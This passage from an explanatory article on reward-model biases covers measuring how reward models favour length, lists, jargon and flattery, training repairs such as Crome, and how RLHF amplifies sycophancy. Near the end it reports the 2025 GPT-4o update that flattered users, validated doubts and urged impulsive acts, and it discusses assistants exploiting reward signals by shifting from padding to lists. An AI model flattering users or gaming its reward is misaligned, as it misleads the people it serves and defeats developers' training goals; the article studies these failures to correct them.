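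To compare the third measurement with the others, we have to turn scores into choice probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula does this in principle, but reward models use very different scales. Nadaf found that the scores of the two responses in a helpfulness pair differed by an average of 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Applying the formula directly to these gaps would imply that 99.8% of people prefer the higher-scoring response in a typical pair according to Skywork, and 52% according to ArmoRM. Developers therefore need to first multiply the scores by the factor that best predicts people's choices in a separate set of comparisons.

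They should then average the predicted probabilities rather than count the pairs in which the attribute got the higher score. If 55% of people prefer the longer version in every pair, an accurate reward model will score the longer version slightly higher every time. A count would show the model favouring length in 100% of pairs, even though it doesn't exaggerate people's preference. The 89.5% figure for lists is a count of this kind, so it doesn't measure how strongly the models prefer lists.

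Here are four patterns that the measurements could show for length, with invented numbers:

| Explanation | People choose the longer version | Longer response won in the training data | Reward model's prediction for the longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want length | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| Length accompanies quality | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| The model exaggerates | 55% | 57% | 75% |
| The model inherited the preference | 50% | 50% | 60% |

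If people want longer answers, a reward model that favors them is correct, and making it ignore length would make it less accurate. If a developer still wants shorter answers, to save money or readers' time, it is better to leave the reward model unchanged and subtract an explicit length penalty from its score. A 60% preference for the longer answer corresponds to a difference of 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a penalty of 0.41 for the extra words would offset it.

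When length is correlated with quality but doesn't contribute to it, the training data need more pairs in which the two don't go together, such as a short complete answer against a long incomplete one, or an answer against a padded copy of itself. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs may fall slightly even if this change works, because length was a useful clue to quality in those pairs, as it was in the earlier example where a judge measured completeness badly.

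If the model exaggerates a real preference, the new pairs should be labeled with people's actual choices. Given the numbers in the table, the longer version should win in 55% of the pairs. If it lost in all of them, the model would learn to prefer shorter responses instead.

If a reward model inherited a length preference from its starting model, the remedy is more preference data or a different starting model. Adding pairs that differ only in length should also help, since the original data contained little evidence against the preference.

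Telling these patterns apart takes a fair amount of human data. With 100 independent judgments, the share that favor the longer version has a standard error of 5 points, which is too large to distinguish 50% from 55%. Distinguishing them reliably takes about 800 judgments.

### Repairs in practice

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with a method that treats every attribute as a bias. For each attribute, they looked for training pairs in which neither response had it, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept that response labeled as rejected. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

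Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by only 3.4 points for padding.

For the other two attributes, disagreement increased, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. This was predictable from the first and third measurements before training. Jargon was a much better candidate, because people and models disagreed about it and the training data slightly favoured it.

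*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) offers an easier way to find candidate attributes. It fits the same kind of regression to choices made by people, reward models and language-model judges, using attributes that a language model discovers in the data. The weights are only associations, but the researchers also test them with an intervention, telling a language model to write responses with the attributes a judge seems to favour. The judges consistently prefer those responses.

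OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company diagnosed a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1. Answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared outputs for the same training task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs containing either word.

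This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and that may have raised their reward. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would have isolated it. OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data.

Goblins also became more common by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to answers with that personality. So measuring a reward model's effects only on the prompts where a developer uses it may miss changes in behaviour on other prompts.

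*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure. For example, an assistant no longer rewarded for padding may use more lists instead. It therefore makes sense to measure all the attributes again after each correction, not just the targeted one.

### Training on what should matter

The repairs so far require developers to know which attributes are causing trouble. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the attributes that should matter instead. Their method, Crome, has three steps:

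1. A language model lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of these attributes. The better version becomes the winner of a new training pair.
3. Two answers to one question become a pair for an unrelated question, with a label that says they are tied. Neither answers the new question, so differences in length or formatting shouldn't matter.

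If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the training loss for a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal. The researchers also drop new pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence.

They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. These are accuracies on RewardBench for models that started from Gemma-2-9B and compare two responses directly:

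| Training method | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome was also more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 tests that change the wording or add irrelevant text without changing the meaning. But when both were trained as Bradley-Terry reward models from the same starting point, RRM did better on difficult chat, scoring 69.2% to Crome's 65.8%.

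When each reward model chose the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. With four responses to choose from, the figures were 28% and 14%.

Crome assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on the kinds of attributes that the language model names. It doesn't check those attributes against people's choices, so it skips the first of the three measurements. If people find answers with lists easier to read, but the language model doesn't name readability, Crome may teach the reward model to ignore something people value.

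The theoretical analysis makes further assumptions, including that rewrites are perfect and that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. Adding detail to an answer violates the last assumption because it also makes the answer longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in practice, and the tied pairs are partly meant to deal with it. Every version they tried with some form of tied pairs did better than the version without them.

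### From effects to optimisation

Even a correct estimate of an attribute's effect on the reward doesn't tell us how often an assistant will use the attribute after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the connection. They model training as a reweighting of the responses the assistant already writes:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

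A larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Suppose a share $p$ of the assistant's responses to a prompt have the attribute. When $\beta$ is small, training changes that share by approximately

$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average scores of the assistant's own responses with and without the attribute. This gap is the naive difference in means, not the effect that RATE estimates. If a reward model rewards only length, and the assistant's agreeable answers happen to be longer, training will make the assistant more agreeable. A developer therefore needs the causal effect to decide what to repair, and the association in the assistant's own responses to predict what training will increase.

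Under strong optimisation, even that association can point the wrong way, because the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose half of an assistant's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. The corrections all score 0. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score −1 and 10% score +3, so agreeing lowers the average score by 0.6. Now suppose the developer samples several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score:

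| Answers sampled | How often the chosen answer agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of a few answers reduces agreement, consistent with the average effect. But a sample of 64 answers nearly always includes one of the rare agreeing answers that score +3. A developer should therefore check which attributes are common among the highest-scoring responses before relying on an average effect.

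In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, average scores were good predictors of whether selecting high-scoring responses would increase agreement with the user. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several new responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The reversal in the table is possible in theory, and the paper gives its own example, but it wasn't the main pattern in these results.

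### When people reward the wrong thing

The three measurements can show that a reward model matches people's choices, but not that those choices are a good objective. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

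The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't estimate how much each change contributed.

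Better data about users' preferences might not have stopped the release. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. If users prefer agreement, and both the training data and the reward model reflect that preference, the measurements will match the first row of the table for length and correctly suggest that the reward model has learned what users reward.

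The decision to discourage sycophancy has to come from somewhere else, such as a written standard for the assistant's behaviour. OpenAI already had one that discouraged sycophancy. After the rollback, it began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

Shapira and colleagues propose a way to enforce such a decision in training. On prompts where the user is wrong, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its level before this training, so the rest of the reward can stay as it is. They haven't tested the method in training, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement, because an assistant could otherwise learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

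They also conjecture that reward models are more sycophantic when trained on ratings from the users who asked the questions than when trained on ratings from independent readers. If a question contains a mistake, the user who asked it may believe that mistake, so an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the judge. Researchers could test this by having people who asked the questions and people who didn't judge the same pairs of answers, then comparing how much agreement with the user affects each group's preferences.
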